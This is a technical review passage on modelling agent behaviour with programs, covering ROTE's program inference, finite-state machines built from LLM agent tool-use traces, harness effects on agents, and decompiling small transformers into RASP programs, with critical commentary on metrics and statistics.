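Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in two simulated worlds. The first, Construction, is a 10×10 grid with walls and coloured blocks, where an agent can stay put, move in four directions or interact with a block. Some agents followed one of ten hand-written scripts, such as patrolling the walls clockwise or carrying a green block towards a corner. Ten people also played, each interpreting the same ten tasks in their own way. The second, Partnr, is a household simulator, where the agents were language models doing chores such as finding a plate and cleaning it in the kitchen.

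The comparison included three other methods. Behaviour cloning trains a neural predictor to imitate recorded actions. Inverse planning looks for goals and beliefs that would make the actions sensible, then predicts what an agent with those goals would do next. Direct prompting asks a language model for the next action. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the methods that use a language model, tested with two small models, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and Llama-3.1-8B. The Construction figures cover several actions ahead, while the Partnr figures cover only the next action.

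| Agents | Language model used for prediction | Inverse planning | Direct prompting | ROTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | DeepSeek-Coder | 0.0% | 31.0% | 47.9% |
| Scripts | Llama | 20.2% | 34.0% | 47.7% |
| People | DeepSeek-Coder | 0.0% | 15.1% | 29.6% |
| People | Llama | 15.6% | 17.1% | 30.5% |
| Partnr agents | DeepSeek-Coder | 0.0% | 11.3% | 53.7% |
| Partnr agents | Llama | 5.0% | 17.0% | 43.9% |

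ROTE also significantly outperformed behaviour cloning in all three settings, even though the cloning network had trained at length on the behaviour it had to predict.

The table's comparison with inverse planning may mostly show that small language models can write usable Python more easily than they can run AutoToM, the inverse-planning system tested. Random guessing among six actions is right 16.7% of the time, so AutoToM's score of exactly zero with DeepSeek-Coder suggests that it wasn't working at all with that model. With Llama, it did little better than chance. However, *AutoToM* (Zhang et al., 2025) reports that the system outperformed other methods, including large reasoning models, on five benchmarks.

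To compare ROTE with human judgement, Jha and colleagues asked 25 people to watch another person's play and predict the next five actions, and ran a similar study with the scripted agents. They describe ROTE's accuracy as human-level. For the scripted agents, the difference between ROTE and people was not statistically significant (p = 0.31 for one action ahead and 0.17 for several), but this does not show that the two are equally accurate. Human predictors also saw three extra records of each agent beforehand. On some tasks, ROTE and people differed far more than the averages suggest. When predicting human players, ROTE did better than people on repetitive routines such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", while people were much better at recognising a clockwise patrol or an attempt to move all the pink blocks to a corner.

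ROTE might do well simply because many of the agents repeat themselves. Jha and colleagues checked this and found that ROTE's accuracy correlated at 0.064 with how often an agent repeated an action and at 0.303 with how often it returned to an earlier state. They call both correlations extremely low. That is true of the first, but the second is high enough that repetition could explain some of ROTE's success.

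### What the Partnr score covers

The Partnr results are the most relevant to modelling language models, but ROTE had to predict only part of each action. It chose the agent's next high-level tool, such as "explore", "pick" or "place", from a list of 19, and a prediction of "pick" counted as correct whichever object the agent picked up. Jha and colleagues limited the task this way because some of the other methods needed a fixed list of actions. Guessing evenly among the 19 tools would be right about 5% of the time, but always answering "explore" would do far better if agents spend much of their time exploring.

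One of the sample programs that they print for Partnr comes close to doing exactly this. Its main decision begins roughly as follows:

```
if "Explore" in tool_list:
    tool = "Explore"
elif "Pick" in tool_list and "Standing" in agent_state:
    tool = "Pick"
```

Here `tool_list` contains the tools available to the agent. If "Explore" is always available, the program never reaches its second condition, and the code for picking things up and putting them down never runs. A program like this could receive a reasonably high weight without describing how the agent does a chore. This is only one sample, and the paper doesn't say how much weight it received, but it is a reason to read the programs as well as the score.

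The experiment also varied how strictly the programs had to be state machines. In the strictest version, the language model first listed an agent's states and the moves between them, then turned the list into code. For scripted agents, which really were state machines, this lowered DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy only slightly, from 47.9% to 45.7%. On Partnr, it fell from 53.7% to 44.0%. Jha and colleagues conclude that strict state machines suit routines better than goal-directed agents that can see only part of their surroundings. In one printed example, the language model added a "charge" state for recharging a battery, which the agents could not do.

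Llama's figures don't fit this conclusion. Its accuracy on Partnr was 51.0% with strict state machines and 43.9% without. The standard errors are about 7 points, though, so the difference could easily be chance. Whether the structure hurts may depend on which language model fills it in. How the states are found also matters, and other methods learn them from the records instead of asking a language model to guess.

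### Reusing the same programs

A program is useful partly because it can run in a new environment. Jha and colleagues gave ROTE 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour, moved the agent to a different grid and used ROTE to predict its next ten actions, without changing the programs or their weights. Accuracy was lower than on the original grid, but ROTE still did significantly better than all three alternatives. This makes sense because a program that follows walls works wherever the walls are, while one that had memorised "left, left, down" would fail.

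Reusing programs also makes long predictions faster. ROTE is slower than behaviour cloning or direct prompting for a single action, because the language model has to write all the programs first. Each further step only requires running some short Python code, while direct prompting and AutoToM have to generate new text every time, so ROTE's running time grows orders of magnitude more slowly than theirs.

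### Children, keys and a rule that nobody proposed

Qin and colleagues used similar methods to study how children form hypotheses. They reanalysed an experiment in which 100 children aged 7 to 10 had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. A teacher had told them, wrongly, to match the colours. The number on the correct key equalled the number of shapes on the box. Although 66% of the children opened every box, only 15% then used the correct rule to choose keys for new boxes.

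Their model tracks a small set of hypotheses about which keys open which boxes, and includes a parameter ρ for how reliable the keys seem. If a hypothesis predicts that a key will work, the key succeeds with probability ρ and fails with probability 1 − ρ under that hypothesis. With ρ at 1, a single failure eliminates the hypothesis. With ρ at 0.8, a failure only cuts its weight to a fifth relative to a hypothesis that predicted failure, so it can be sensible to try the same key again, as children often did. The parameter ρ plays much the same role as ε in the action example.

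The model can also invent new hypotheses during the task. Qin and colleagues compared how well it fitted the children's progress with how well versions lacking this ability, the reliability parameter or both did. The full model had an average negative log-likelihood of 46, where lower is better. This rose to 100 without the reliability parameter, 109 without new hypotheses and 327 without either. When the researchers used the fitted models to predict each child's next key, inventing hypotheses still clearly improved the predictions, but the reliability parameter made no significant difference.

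The versions that could not invent hypotheses always ended up with the correct rule, while most children never found it. These versions succeeded because the researchers had put the rule on the initial list, though with a prior of only 0.02. A method that starts with the right answer among its candidates will make learning look easier than it is.

In another version, language models wrote the hypotheses as short Python functions that take a key and a box and return true or false. These programs describe the boxes, not the player, so they don't model the language models' behaviour. An earlier version of the paper, *Hypothesis Generation and Inductive Inference in Children and Language Models*, called the language-model agents "model organisms", or controllable stand-ins for studying inference. The current version drops the comparison and warns against treating the agents as a cognitive model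 of children. The agents always tried the colour rule first and inspected the boxes systematically, but 21 of the 100 children did not try that rule first and 30 never inspected a box.

In the study by Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote ten hypotheses at a time and never found the correct rule, even when the prompt stated how many shapes were on each box. It still opened the boxes with patched rules such as "the shapes match or the numbers match". GPT-5.2 found the correct rule in some runs while writing only one hypothesis at a time. Reweighting could not make up for a language model's failure to write the right program.

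### What the weights add to a single best program

In ROTE, averaging over many programs did not predict noticeably better than using the best one. Jha and colleagues found about the same accuracy whether they kept the top 1, 10 or 30 programs, perhaps because one program usually had nearly all the weight.

The weights are more useful for deciding what to test next, which a single best program doesn't help with. The models of Qin and colleagues choose the key and box whose result should change the weights the most. Researchers could choose tests for a language model the same way. In the earlier example, testing a situation where the two programs disagree can shift the odds between them by a factor of 45, while testing one where both predict "left" doesn't help show which is right.

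Revising one program can also work better than weighing several fresh ones. *RevengeBench* includes a method modelled on ROTE, in which GPT-5 writes five candidate programs from one round of games and keeps the best. Its average distance from the target was 0.23, on a scale from 0 (identical actions) to 1 (completely different actions). When GPT-5 instead revised a single program over five rounds, without designing any experiments of its own, the distance was 0.16. This suggests that generating programs well matters at least as much as weighting them well, but it isn't a clean test of the Bayesian part, because the revised program had new games to draw on each round and five candidates are far fewer than ROTE's 30.

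### A confident posterior over wrong programs

Posterior probabilities add up to 1 over the proposed programs, so they only measure how the candidates compare with one another. A program can have a posterior of 0.99 and still be a poor model of the language model's decisions.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) illustrates this with two hypotheses about a coin, one that it lands heads 20% of the time and the other that it does so 80% of the time. Suppose the coin is fair, so both are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. If 100 tosses give 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. A fair coin produces a gap at least this large, in either direction, more than a third of the time. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) identifies the same behaviour as the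 reason biologists get implausibly certain results when they infer evolutionary trees, and *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents it in macroeconomics and neuroscience.

The same problem can arise with programs for an agent's actions, where setting the noise level ε too low makes a poor program look almost certain. Suppose two equally long programs are both wrong, and one matches 21 of 40 actions while the other matches 19. With ε at 0.1, the first is favoured by 45², or 2,025 to 1, so its posterior is 0.9995. But its normalised likelihood is only 0.148, below the 0.167 achieved by guessing at random among six actions. Raising ε to 0.475, the first program's actual error rate, lowers its posterior to 0.97 and raises its normalised likelihood to 0.23.

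More data would not solve the problem. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) points out that a prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but more data do not add a missing model. According to *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), the posterior then tends to concentrate on the best available approximation, and researchers need checks from outside the Bayesian calculation to find out whether that approximation is good enough.

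ROTE has little protection against this. It replaces only programs that match none of the 20 recorded actions, and random guessing would match about three, so it would keep a set of 30 mediocre programs. The programs might also share a mistake, since one language model writes them all. ROTE has an optional first step that summarises the record in English. In one printed example, the summary described a patrolling agent's behaviour as "essentially random exploration", and programs based on that summary are unlikely to include a patrol. On Partnr, this step cut DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy from 53.7% to 16.0%. With a third language model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, no version of ROTE got more than 11.4% of the Partnr predictions right, while asking the model directly got 33.3%.

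Aliased programs, like those found for the puzzle errors, distort the weights in another way. If a language model writes the same rule in five forms, each form gets a share of the posterior, so the rule's total weight depends partly on how many ways it can be written. Grouping programs that make the same predictions would show the total support for each distinct behaviour, but not which version of the code is closest to the agent's mechanism.

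A simple safeguard against missing programs is to add a candidate that guesses at random. In the example with 40 actions and ε at 0.1, this candidate would have a posterior of 0.99 if it had the same prior as the other two. The researcher would then know to look for better programs before interpreting the ones already found.

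## State machines built from records of tool use

For the strict state machines in Jha and colleagues' household experiment, a language model had to guess the agent's states. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) instead gets the states from the records themselves, and builds finite-state machines for agents that use tools. The record of one run, called a trace, can be long. One of the paper's datasets has 2,000 traces of a coding agent, which takes 87 steps on average to search files, edit them and run the result.

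### From a trace to a machine

A trace is a list of messages from the user, the language model and the tools. The method turns a collection of traces into one machine in four steps.

1. Software gives every message an activity label. If the message calls a tool, the label is usually the tool's name. For SWE-agent, the coding agent, fixed rules sort 175 different commands into a few groups, such as "search", "edit" and "execute".
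2. The software arranges the label sequences in a prefix tree, where traces share a path for as long as they agree and branch at the first difference.
3. It merges all the states that the same activity leads to.
4. It deletes any transition that occurs only once in the whole collection, unless that is the only way out of its state.

Cho and colleagues illustrate the merging with the trace user, search, edit, search, execute. Its prefix tree is a line of six states, a start and one for each message. Two of the six follow a search, so they become one state, and the line folds into a loop:

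```
start  → user
user   → search
search → edit or execute
edit   → search
```

The machine now permits sequences that the trace does not contain. It can repeat the loop any number of times, or go from search to execute without editing. This lets it follow new traces, most of which have a full sequence of activities that never occurred in the training data.

The price is that the machine remembers only the last activity. To predict the next one, it uses the counts from the training traces:

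P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (Σ C(q, a′) + |A|)

Here C(q, a) is how often activity a followed state q, the sum runs over all activities, and |A| is the number of different activities. Adding 1 keeps unseen transitions from getting a probability of zero. If ten traces all look like the example, edit and execute each follow search ten times. With four activities in total, these two each get a probability of 11/24, or about 0.46. But the agent always edited after its first search and executed after its second, a rule that is in the prefix tree but is lost in the merged machine.

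Merging by last activity also fixes the machine's size at one state per activity plus the start. Cho and colleagues' machines have 7 to 43 states because their datasets have 6 to 42 activities. A small machine therefore shows how coarsely the researchers labelled the messages and isn't evidence that the agent is simple.

### Replay fitness

To test a machine, Cho and colleagues replay held-out traces through it. The replay fitness of a trace is

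fitness = k / T

where T is the number of activities and k is how many of them the machine can follow. In the example, the trace user, search, edit, execute has a fitness of 3/4, because the machine has no transition from edit to execute. The fitness of a collection is the average over its traces.

The twelve public datasets contain almost 32,000 traces of coding, web browsing, desktop and phone use, customer service and teams of agents. Not all the traces come from an agent's own attempts; Mind2Web, for example, consists of demonstrations. Held-out fitness was at least 0.997 on every dataset.

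A machine can reach high fitness by permitting too much. A single state that allows every activity would score 1.000, so Cho and colleagues also replayed false traces. On the eight datasets they use for their main results, the machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real traces with the order shuffled. Subtler changes were harder to detect. When one activity was deleted from a real trace, the machines rejected the result between 61% and 98% of the time, depending on the dataset.

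### Why records of behaviour are not enough

These traces are all positive examples, meaning they record things the agent did and don't show what it could never do. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that, in general, no number of positive examples alone is enough to identify the machine that generated them.

Suppose an agent alternates between searching and editing, and a learner has to work out from its traces whether there is a limit on the number of rounds. The limit could be any number, or there could be none. To get the last case right, the learner must settle on "no limit" after a finite number of traces. If the longest of those traces has 12 rounds, an agent with a limit of 12 could have produced them all. The learner would be wrong about that agent, and no later trace would correct the mistake, because an agent without a limit could produce the same traces. A negative example, such as the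 information that 13 rounds never happen, would rule out "no limit".

Cho and colleagues avoid the problem by asking an easier question. They look only for the pairs of activities that can follow each other, and with a fixed list of activities there are finitely many pairs to find. If each of r transitions appears in at least a fraction p of traces, the chance of having seen them all is at least 1 − δ after

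N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ)

independent traces. For SWE-agent's 51 transitions, with p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 693 traces. What the method finds, though, is a table of neighbours. An agent that stops after 12 rounds and one that never has to stop would give the same machine, and the paper is explicit that it does not recover the process that generates the behaviour.

### Other ways to merge states

Other learning algorithms start from the same kind of tree but merge by different rules. The table compares their results on the SWE-agent traces.

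| Method | States | Held-out fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Merge by last activity | 25 | 0.999 |
| Alergia | 35 | 0.999 |
| k-Tails (k = 1) | 75 | 0.996 |
| k-Tails (k = 2) | 333 | 0.971 |
| RPNI | 59,510 | 0.646 |
| EDSM | 1 | 1.000 |

k-Tails merges states that have the same possible continuations for the next k steps. EDSM needs negative examples to tell good merges from bad ones. It had none, so it merged everything into one state and got a perfect and meaningless fitness.

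RPNI overfitted badly. Its machine is nearly the whole prefix tree, so it stores the training traces and cannot follow new ones. Most of its states also have too few visits to give reliable probabilities. Averaged over five datasets, RPNI predicted the next activity less well than a baseline that ignores the trace and uses only the overall frequency of each activity.

However, this is a weak test of RPNI. Textbook RPNI uses negative examples to block merges, so without them it should merge nearly all states, as EDSM did. Cho and colleagues' version instead merged conservatively and reached the 120-second time limit on most datasets. Alergia is a fairer comparison because it is designed for positive examples. It matched the simple rule's fitness on every dataset, using 1 to 6 times as many states.

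*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses Alergia and also automates the labelling. A language model reads all the runs, proposes categories for the agent's actions and their results, merges categories that mean the same thing, and labels every step. Alergia then merges two states only if what happens after them is statistically similar. Given enough traces like the one in the example, it would keep the two searches separate, because editing follows one and execution follows the other. Its states can therefore represent something the labels leave out, such as whether the agent has already made an edit. The drawback is that the names and number of states now depend on more choices, including the language model's.

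### Predicting the next step

Cho and colleagues report the accuracy of next-step predictions in bits, which convert directly into normalised likelihood. Their machines average 0.93 bits over five datasets, or a normalised likelihood of about 0.52. The normalised likelihood is 0.18 for predictions based only on how common each activity is, and 0.09 for RPNI's machines. Knowing the last activity is very useful for prediction.

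A longer memory improves prediction further. On the same 22,288 held-out SWE-agent steps, the machine's most probable activity was correct 65.7% of the time, compared with 85.0% for a small recurrent network that reads up to 50 earlier activities. The network also did better on all three sets of customer-service traces.

On SWE-smith, another set of coding traces, the order is reversed, with the machine at 100% and the network at 85.8%. The 100% is hard to believe because, according to the same paper, knowing the last activity in these traces still leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty about the next one. That figure would be zero if a machine with no other memory could always predict the next activity.

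The machine can also help a language model predict what an agent will do. On one set of customer-service traces, GPT-4.1 mini correctly predicted 27.6% of next activities from the trace alone. Its accuracy rose to 65.1% when the prompt included the machine's probabilities for the next step and some common continuations. It reached only 52.2% with a description of the entire machine, so GPT-4.1 mini seems to have trouble using a full description of even a 19-state machine. The researchers chose the shorter format using this dataset, but on the seven other datasets they tried, it also beat an existing method that summarises successful runs as typical workflows.

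### Predicting failure

To predict whether a run will fail, Cho and colleagues measure how often it visits each state of the machine, how long the messages there are, how often errors occur and how improbable the run's transitions are. They train a standard classifier on these measurements. Its score is the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and equals the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen failed run as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen successful one.

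The AUROC on held-out runs was 0.94 for customer service at a telecom company, between 0.77 and 0.90 on seven other datasets, and lowest on SWE-smith, at 0.70. Replay fitness alone scored about 0.5 because failed runs mostly use the same transitions as successful ones, though in different proportions. On SWE-agent, failed runs returned to an earlier part of the machine 54.8 times on average, compared with 25.3 times for successful runs.

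The machine itself lacks much of this information, such as message lengths and errors. With a simpler classifier on SWE-agent, the measurements for each state scored 0.813, while statistics of the activity sequence, calculated without the machine or message content, scored 0.793.

Cho and colleagues also simulated a monitor that stops a run when it loops too much. On SWE-agent it caught 95.5% of failures, on average about a third of the way through the run, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. But 84.3% of all runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have been correct almost as often.

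### One machine for four language models

The customer-service traces come from tau2-bench, a test in which four models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) handled the same tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. All four used the same harness, which is the tools, prompts and surrounding software that let a language model act as an agent. For each company, Cho and colleagues built one machine from all four models' traces, and it replayed every model's traces with a fitness of 1.000. They infer that, within these tasks, the harness shapes the structure of behaviour more than the language model does.

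The pooled machine is poor evidence for this, because it contains the transitions of all four models. If one agent always tested its work and another never did, a machine built from both would permit both habits and replay each agent perfectly. Building the machine from one model and replaying another is more informative. Average fitness was then 0.962 for the airline, 0.972 for the shop and 0.990 for the telecom company. Airline conversations have about 25 steps, so the first model's machine disallowed roughly one step in each. The models share most, but not all, of their transitions.

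Some of that agreement also comes from steps where a language model decides nothing. The next message after a call to the order lookup tool was always the tool's reply, and the agent can't do anything after writing to the customer until the customer answers. Replay fitness counts these steps like any others.

The more basic problem is that replay fitness checks only which transitions occur, not how often. Suppose two coding agents work in the same harness. After an edit, one runs the tests 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, and otherwise they go back to searching. Both replay perfectly on the same machine. But predicting the second agent's choices after an edit with the first agent's probabilities gives a normalised likelihood of 0.06, compared with 0.82 using the second agent's own probabilities. Cho and colleagues write that the four models differ in their transition probabilities,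 and those probabilities are most of what a behavioural model has to explain.

Machines with the same structure can represent different behaviour. On tau2-bench, machines built separately from successful and failed runs had identical structures, yet the classifier could tell success from failure with an AUROC of up to 0.94.

### Studies that vary the harness

Cho and colleagues compared several models in one harness, so their experiment cannot show how much a different harness would have changed the results. Other studies have run the same model in more than one harness. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) compares how often agents take each kind of action, using a measure of divergence that runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for no overlap. Changing the harness gave values of 0.17 to 0.35, while two differently trained versions of one model in the same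 harness differed by less than 0.003. The harness evidently matters a lot, but two versions of one model are so similar that comparing them gives little evidence about models from different companies.

*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) reports a more even result. Claude 3.5 diverged by 0.533 between two harnesses, and different generations of models from one family diverged by 0.518. The first figure may be unusually high because one harness, Agentless, takes the model through a nearly fixed sequence of steps and leaves it little to decide.

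Language models have recognisable habits within a single harness. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models small coding tasks that tested, for example, whether they check their edits and how they recover from errors. Classifiers fitted to individual harnesses identified the model from its actions 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the harness, compared with about 4% for guessing. Models can differ widely even in a simple operation. In one generic harness, GPT-5.5 used Python scripts for 69.0% of its edits and Claude Opus 4.7 for 4.6% (*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, 2026).

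Some of these habits persist across harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports on three models that each attempted 642 coding tasks in three harnesses. Inkling spent 42–51% of its time reading and searching in all three, while GLM-5.3 spent 30–58% of its time testing, building and checking code. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 80 models in 50 harnesses and subtracted the average effect of each harness and task. Of 318 features of the agents' actions and language, 79 still distinguished the models consistently.

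These results suggest a narrower conclusion than Cho and colleagues' own. A harness determines which steps are possible, and a rigid one can dictate their order. Where it leaves a choice, the language model strongly influences how often the agent takes each step. Replay fitness measures only whether the steps taken were possible, so one would expect all four models to score 1.000 whether they took each step at similar or very different rates.

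## Programs extracted from a transformer's weights

Researchers inferred every program described so far from behaviour, such as records of an agent's tool use, so none of them shows how the network itself chose each step. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues instead rewrite a trained network's weights as a program that computes the same thing, then delete whatever the output doesn't depend on. This is a form of decompilation, which in programming means recovering readable code from a finished program. The networks are small and not general-purpose language models; each learned a single formal task from scratch, such as copying or sorting a list.

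### A programming language that mirrors the network

Today's language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens at numbered positions. At each position, an attention head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one based on how well their contents match, then uses the weights to average the information at those positions. After each round of attention, a small network called an MLP transforms the contents of each position separately.

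In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Huang and colleagues use their own dialect, D-RASP (short for "Decompiled RASP"), which has four main operations.

| Operation | Part of the transformer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `select` | comparison inside an attention head | a score for each pair of positions |
| `aggregate` | averaging inside an attention head | a weighted average over positions |
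| `element_wise_op` | MLP | a new value computed at each position separately |
| `project` | output step | a score for each possible next token |

The `aggregate` operation turns the scores into weights with the softmax rule, applied to the current position and all earlier ones.

Three lines are enough to find the most frequent letter in a string:

```
counts     = aggregate(no selector, token)
scores     = project(counts, same letter)
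prediction = softmax(scores)
```

Without a selector, every position has the same weight, so averaging the tokens gives the frequency of each letter. In "obro", o has a frequency of 1/2, and b and r have 1/4 each. The second line multiplies these frequencies by a large number and uses the results as scores for the answer, so o scores highest.

Earlier work mostly went from programs to weights, or used networks designed to be readable. Tracr (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) compiles a RASP program into transformer weights, so researchers can practise on networks whose program they know. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), Thurnherr and Riesen trained another network to turn such weights back into RASP programs. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained a modified transformer that software can convert into a readable program. Zhang, Bi and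 colleagues did something similar with their Discrete Transformer architecture in *Weights to Code* (2026). Huang and colleagues instead decompile transformers that have the standard GPT-2 design and were trained in the ordinary way.

### Translating the weights

A transformer keeps a running total at each position, to which every attention head and MLP adds its output. Each term in this total has its own path through the network. One path might carry the token itself, and another might carry the average of earlier tokens that a particular head computed. The translation gives each path its own variable, starting from two that D-RASP provides, `token` and `pos` (the position number).

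Before each head or MLP reads the running total, layer normalisation divides the total by its standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on all the terms at once, so the terms can no longer be handled separately. Huang and colleagues assume that replacing this division with multiplication by a fixed constant c would barely change the output. The terms could then be handled separately, because c(x + y) = cx + cy. Huang and colleagues prove that if a GPT-2-style transformer strictly satisfies this assumption, there is a D-RASP program that gives exactly the same output for every input.

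This program is far too long to read. With four heads per layer, each variable produces four new ones, and passing the old and new variables through the MLP doubles the total. So the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20,000 after four layers. Each head also needs a `select` line for every pair of variables. The fourth layer starts with 2,000 variables, so it needs 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, of these lines. The full translation of a four-layer transformer trained to find the most frequent letter has 16,201,616 lines, and a one-layer version has 56. Both simplify to the same three-line program.

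### Causal pruning and match accuracy

Most of the reduction comes from causal pruning, which cuts a connection inside the network and checks whether the output changes. Where a connection is cut, a learned constant replaces the signal, so that no information about the input gets through. Software tests all the connections together by giving each one an adjustable gate and minimising

difference from the original output + λ × number of connections kept

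A larger λ gives a shorter program that is usually less accurate. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the software first prunes connections between whole heads and MLPs, then individual paths, and finally the separate comparisons inside each head.

Match accuracy measures how faithfully a program reproduces the transformer's outputs, as the fraction of test inputs for which both have the same most probable next token at every position that counts towards the task. If their predictions differ for one number in a copied list, the whole list counts as a mismatch. Huang and colleagues call a decompilation successful if match accuracy reaches 90%, and keep the shortest program that meets this threshold.

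The remaining operations contain large matrices of learned numbers, so the software tries to replace the matrices with primitives, simple operations from a prepared library. One primitive matches identical tokens, another selects the previous position, and a third keeps only the largest entry in a list. The software accepts a replacement only if match accuracy stays high enough. In the published programs, primitives replace 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations. A person has to interpret the others by looking at heat maps of the numbers.

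### A copying program, line by line

One transformer with two layers and a single head in each learned to copy lists of numbers without repeats. Its input is a start marker, the list and a divider, after which it must write the list again and finish with an end marker. In simplified form, the extracted program is:

```
1  s1     = select(q=pos, k=pos, k == q-1)
2  prev   = aggregate(s1, token)
3  s2     = select(q=token, k=prev, k == q)
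4  found  = aggregate(s2, token)
5  score1 = project(found, same token)
6  score2 = project(favour the end marker)
7  output = softmax(score1 + score2)
```

Here `q` is the value at the current position and `k` is the value at the position being compared with it. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6 and the transformer has already copied the first two numbers.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
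| `token` | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | divider | 14 | 23 |
| `prev` | – | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | divider | 14 |

For each position, line 1 selects the one just before it, and line 2 stores the token there. These tokens form the bottom row of the table. The current token, at position 7, is 23. Line 3 searches for a position where `prev` is 23 and finds position 4. Line 4 retrieves the token there, which is 6, and line 5 gives it the highest score, so the transformer writes 6. After that there are no more numbers to copy, and the fixed preference in line 6 produces the end marker. A special rule for the divider, omitted from this version, retrieves the first number in the list.

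The program also shows why the list must not contain repeats. If 23 appeared twice, line 3 would find two positions and line 4 would average the numbers that followed them.

Lines 1 and 2 describe the head in the first layer, and lines 3 and 4 the head in the second. Together they form an induction head, a two-step mechanism that Olsson and colleagues had already described in language models in 2022. The same basic patterns were visible when Huang and colleagues only rounded the learned matrices, without using any primitives. This suggests that the library didn't impose the mechanism, even though it contains both of the comparisons that the program uses.

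The program copies practically every test list correctly, and the transformer copied at least 99% of lists correctly at every length tested. Two correct copies of the same list always match, so these figures are hard to reconcile with the program's reported 94% match accuracy with the transformer. The program's copying and match tests may have used different inputs or settings.

### The link to longer inputs

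Huang and colleagues trained their transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. A transformer length-generalises if it still works on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Theorists had conjectured that this happens when a task has a short RASP program. The copying program suggests why, since "find the last number and write what came after it" works for a list of any length. But the theory didn't establish whether trained transformers contain such programs.

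The experiments covered 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as all strings of correctly nested brackets. For the languages, the transformer had to predict which symbols could come next at each step. A task counts as length-generalising in the table if at least one of the transformers trained on it generalised.

| | Tasks | Successfully decompiled |
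|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, length-generalising | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic, not length-generalising | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, length-generalising | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, not length-generalising | 3 | 0 |

The pattern also holds between models trained on the same task. A four-layer transformer correctly copied every list of up to 50 tokens but only 8.3% of lists with 51 to 100 tokens, and the method could not decompile it. The smaller transformer from the previous example generalised to the longer lists, and the method decompiled it into a seven-line program.

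Huang and colleagues tested whether the method failed on some transformers only because it had to match their erratic output on long inputs, which no short program could do. They took six transformers that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and tried to match their output only on the short ones. This worked for three of the six. The other three seem to have complicated internal workings even where they give the right answers.

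The link between generalising and being decompilable is not perfect, though. Huang and colleagues trained ten transformers with different random seeds on each of the eight algorithmic tasks, and at least 6 of the 80 were exceptions. On one task, two transformers could be decompiled although none of the ten generalised. On another, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

A failure to decompile also doesn't prove that the transformer lacks a simple program. All five failures among the length-generalising languages occurred because a constant could not replace layer normalisation. One of these languages consists only of "abab" repeated any number of times, and the transformer handled it perfectly. Huang and colleagues view failures on non-generalising transformers as a finding about the transformers rather than a fault of the method. That may often be right, but the method's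 output looks the same whether no short program exists or layer normalisation prevents the method from finding one.

### Stronger evidence about the mechanism

A program fitted to behaviour can have any internal structure that gives the right outputs, like the two versions of win-stay-lose-shift that make identical choices. An extracted program gets its structure from the transformer. Each `select` line starts as a product of the network's weight matrices, and pruning intervenes inside the network to test whether the output depends on that line. This makes the program much better evidence about the mechanism than a high score on held-out choices.

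Programs extracted from two snapshots of a single training run show different mechanisms for the same task. The task was to copy strings in which single symbols can repeat but pairs of neighbouring symbols cannot, so the transformer has to match two symbols to find its place. In the program from the earlier snapshot, one comparison matches the current symbol, another matches the symbol before it, and the program adds their scores. In the later program, an MLP first combines the last three symbols into a single item, and the program then compares these items. Both snapshots copied more than 99% of the longest strings correctly, so accuracy alone would give almost no hint that the mechanism had changed.

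The programs for nested brackets also contain details that a person would be unlikely to invent. The programs for maximum depths of 2 and 12 give opening and closing brackets different weights and compensate in later steps, while the program for a maximum depth of 4 uses the obvious method of counting them equally. Both methods give correct answers, so the uneven weights would be very hard to infer from behaviour.

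### What the threshold and pruning leave open

Requiring 90% match accuracy can be strict or lenient, depending on the task. If the task is to copy a list of 100 numbers and mismatches are independent, the program must agree with the transformer on about 99.9% of individual numbers to match the whole list 90% of the time. The requirement is more lenient when the answer is a single bit, because random guessing matches the transformer half the time.

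The mismatches may also follow a pattern. If a transformer had a separate rule for 5% of inputs, a program without that rule could still reach the 90% threshold. Choosing the shortest program that reaches it makes such omissions more likely. Wang and colleagues may likewise have discarded small regularities in rock-paper-scissors by preferring simple programs.

Match accuracy also doesn't measure differences in probability. A transformer that gives its top choice a probability of 0.6 counts as matching a program that gives the same choice 0.99. This hardly matters for sorting a list, but it would matter for a language model that picks each word at random according to its probabilities. Huang and colleagues may widen these differences by multiplying the primitives by 10,000, which makes most choices nearly certain.

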